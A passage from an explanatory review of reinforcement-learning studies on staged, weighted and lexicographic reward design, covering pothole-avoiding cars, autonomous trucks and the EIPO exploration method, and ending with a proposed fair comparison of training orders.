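*Navigating Potholes* (Wang, Piersall and colleagues, 2026) trained a car to approach potholes, and starting with caution did no visible harm. The reward stayed the same throughout and there was no divergence penalty, so only the potholes changed. For the first 300 episodes, the car mostly met large potholes that it could hardly avoid, so it had to learn to slow down. After that, it met a mixture, including many it could steer around within its lane.

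Over five seeds, the staged version learned faster, reached a higher return and varied much less between runs than SAC without the stages. The trained policy steered around the pothole in 92.5% of the cases where this was possible, so its early training on slowing down did not stop it from learning to steer.

The task prevented the parked-robot problem because each episode was a single choice of speed and lane position, after which the car drove past the pothole. A cautious policy could slow down too much, but it couldn't avoid the situations it had to learn about. SAC's entropy bonus also encouraged it to keep trying different positions. These results are therefore stronger evidence for staged practice than for training on a safety reward first.

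### When staging makes no difference

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Tactical decision making for autonomous trucks by deep reinforcement learning*, found no benefit from staging the reward. Their simulated truck first learned to avoid crashes and save the driver's time. The second stage added the cost of energy, and the third added payment for reaching the destination. Every stage kept the earlier terms, and none had a divergence penalty.

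With the costs in real euros, the truck reached its destination on only 7.2% of trips with staged training and 2.5% without it. Under both methods, it mostly crawled along the highway until time ran out. The prices partly explain this. A crawling trip cost about 6.4 euros, whereas an ideal trip would earn a profit of 0.46 euros. A crash or near miss cost 1,000 euros, so driving normally was worse than crawling if it raised that risk by even 0.7 percentage points.

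Pathare and colleagues then divided the driver and energy costs by the distance travelled, which penalised crawling more heavily. Success rose to 73.5% when they introduced the reward's parts in stages and 73.25% when they did not, averaged over five trained models each. The reward's formula mattered far more than the order in which they introduced its parts.

In a separate experiment without stages, they cut the accident penalties to a tenth and tried different weights for the payment. The success rate was 2.2% with a weight of 1, 13.6% with 5, 68.2% with 10 and 99.2% with 20. At the highest weight, only 0.8% of trips ended in accidents. The reward also included a small penalty for changing lanes, so the comparison with the staged experiment isn't exact. Still, the results show that a sum can do well when its weights are tuned, so an untuned sum can be a poor baseline for judging staging.

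### Ranking the rewards instead of weighing them

A lexicographic method ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. It finds the policies that do best on the top objective, then picks the one among them that does best on the next, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second.

In the earlier example with three routes, ranking safety first would send the robot down the back corridor every time, however fast the lobby is. Engineers can relax this by allowing a small loss on the top objective. If they accept an average safety reward of 1.5 instead of 2, the robot can take the lobby on 25% of trips and the back corridor on the rest. Multiplying the speed rewards by 10 wouldn't change that choice, but it would change the best policy under a fixed divergence penalty. The drawback is that the allowance stays the same however much the robot could gain on the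 lower objective by exceeding it, even when a parcel is urgent.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to exploration, where a bonus can lead a program away from rewards it has already found. Its method, EIPO, puts the task reward first by maximising the task reward plus the bonus while requiring the policy to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would.

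Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The exploring policy maximises

(1 + α) · r_task + r_explore

where α here is a weight on the constraint, not a temperature. If the exploring policy earns less task reward than the comparison policy, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and exploration gets more weight. The two policies take turns collecting experience, so neither is a frozen first policy. The updates limit how far each can move from the other, but there is no KL penalty.

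Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per game, and measured the probability that one method would outscore another across the games. The probability of beating training on the task alone was 0.49 for a bonus added with a single fixed weight and 0.65 for EIPO. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. On a smaller set of games, it also outperformed sums whose weight the researchers had tuned for each game. This may be because the best balance changes during training, and in some games EIPO increased exploration towards the end. Its advantage was less consistent with a different exploration bonus.

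One of the alternatives used a KL penalty to keep the exploring policy close to a policy learning from the task reward alone. Across all the games, it did no better than the plain sum with normalised task rewards. On the games where exploration helped most, it did far worse, with an average score of 1.5 against 427 for that sum and 436 for EIPO. The last two averages are very uncertain, with confidence intervals from about 90 to 870, but even the low ends are far above 1.5. Staying close to a policy that had found no reward probably kept the exploring policy from finding any.

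EIPO's ranking would be wrong for the delivery robot's safety reward, because the robot would give up caution whenever caution delayed a parcel. Safety would have to rank first, with a limit on how much of it the robot could trade for speed. Yang and colleagues' limit on collision costs works similarly.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these studies compares auxiliary-first training under a divergence penalty with both task-first training and a well-tuned sum of the rewards. Freitag and colleagues compare task-first training with the sum, but they use no penalty, and their sum uses the same target weight from the start. Ye and colleagues compare both orders, but their Walk-then-Run planner trained for twice as long. In the earlier Residual Policy Gradient experiments, training on both rewards in a single run beat a KL-penalised second stage on all three walking machines, but the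 first stage trained on the basic task.

A fair test would give each method the same tasks, network and total training, including tuning runs. With 10 million steps per method and 2 million per run, engineers could try five weights for the sum or five target weights for the task-first method. For the auxiliary-first method, they could train one first policy and try four values of β. They should also run it with β = 0, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the order. If the first policy will be used for many tasks, a second comparison could divide its training steps among them.

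The test would need separate scores for task success and safety, because in a combined score a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. It should also include at least one task where the robot can stay safe by doing nothing and one where it can't, because the pothole and truck results suggest that the best order may depend on that difference.
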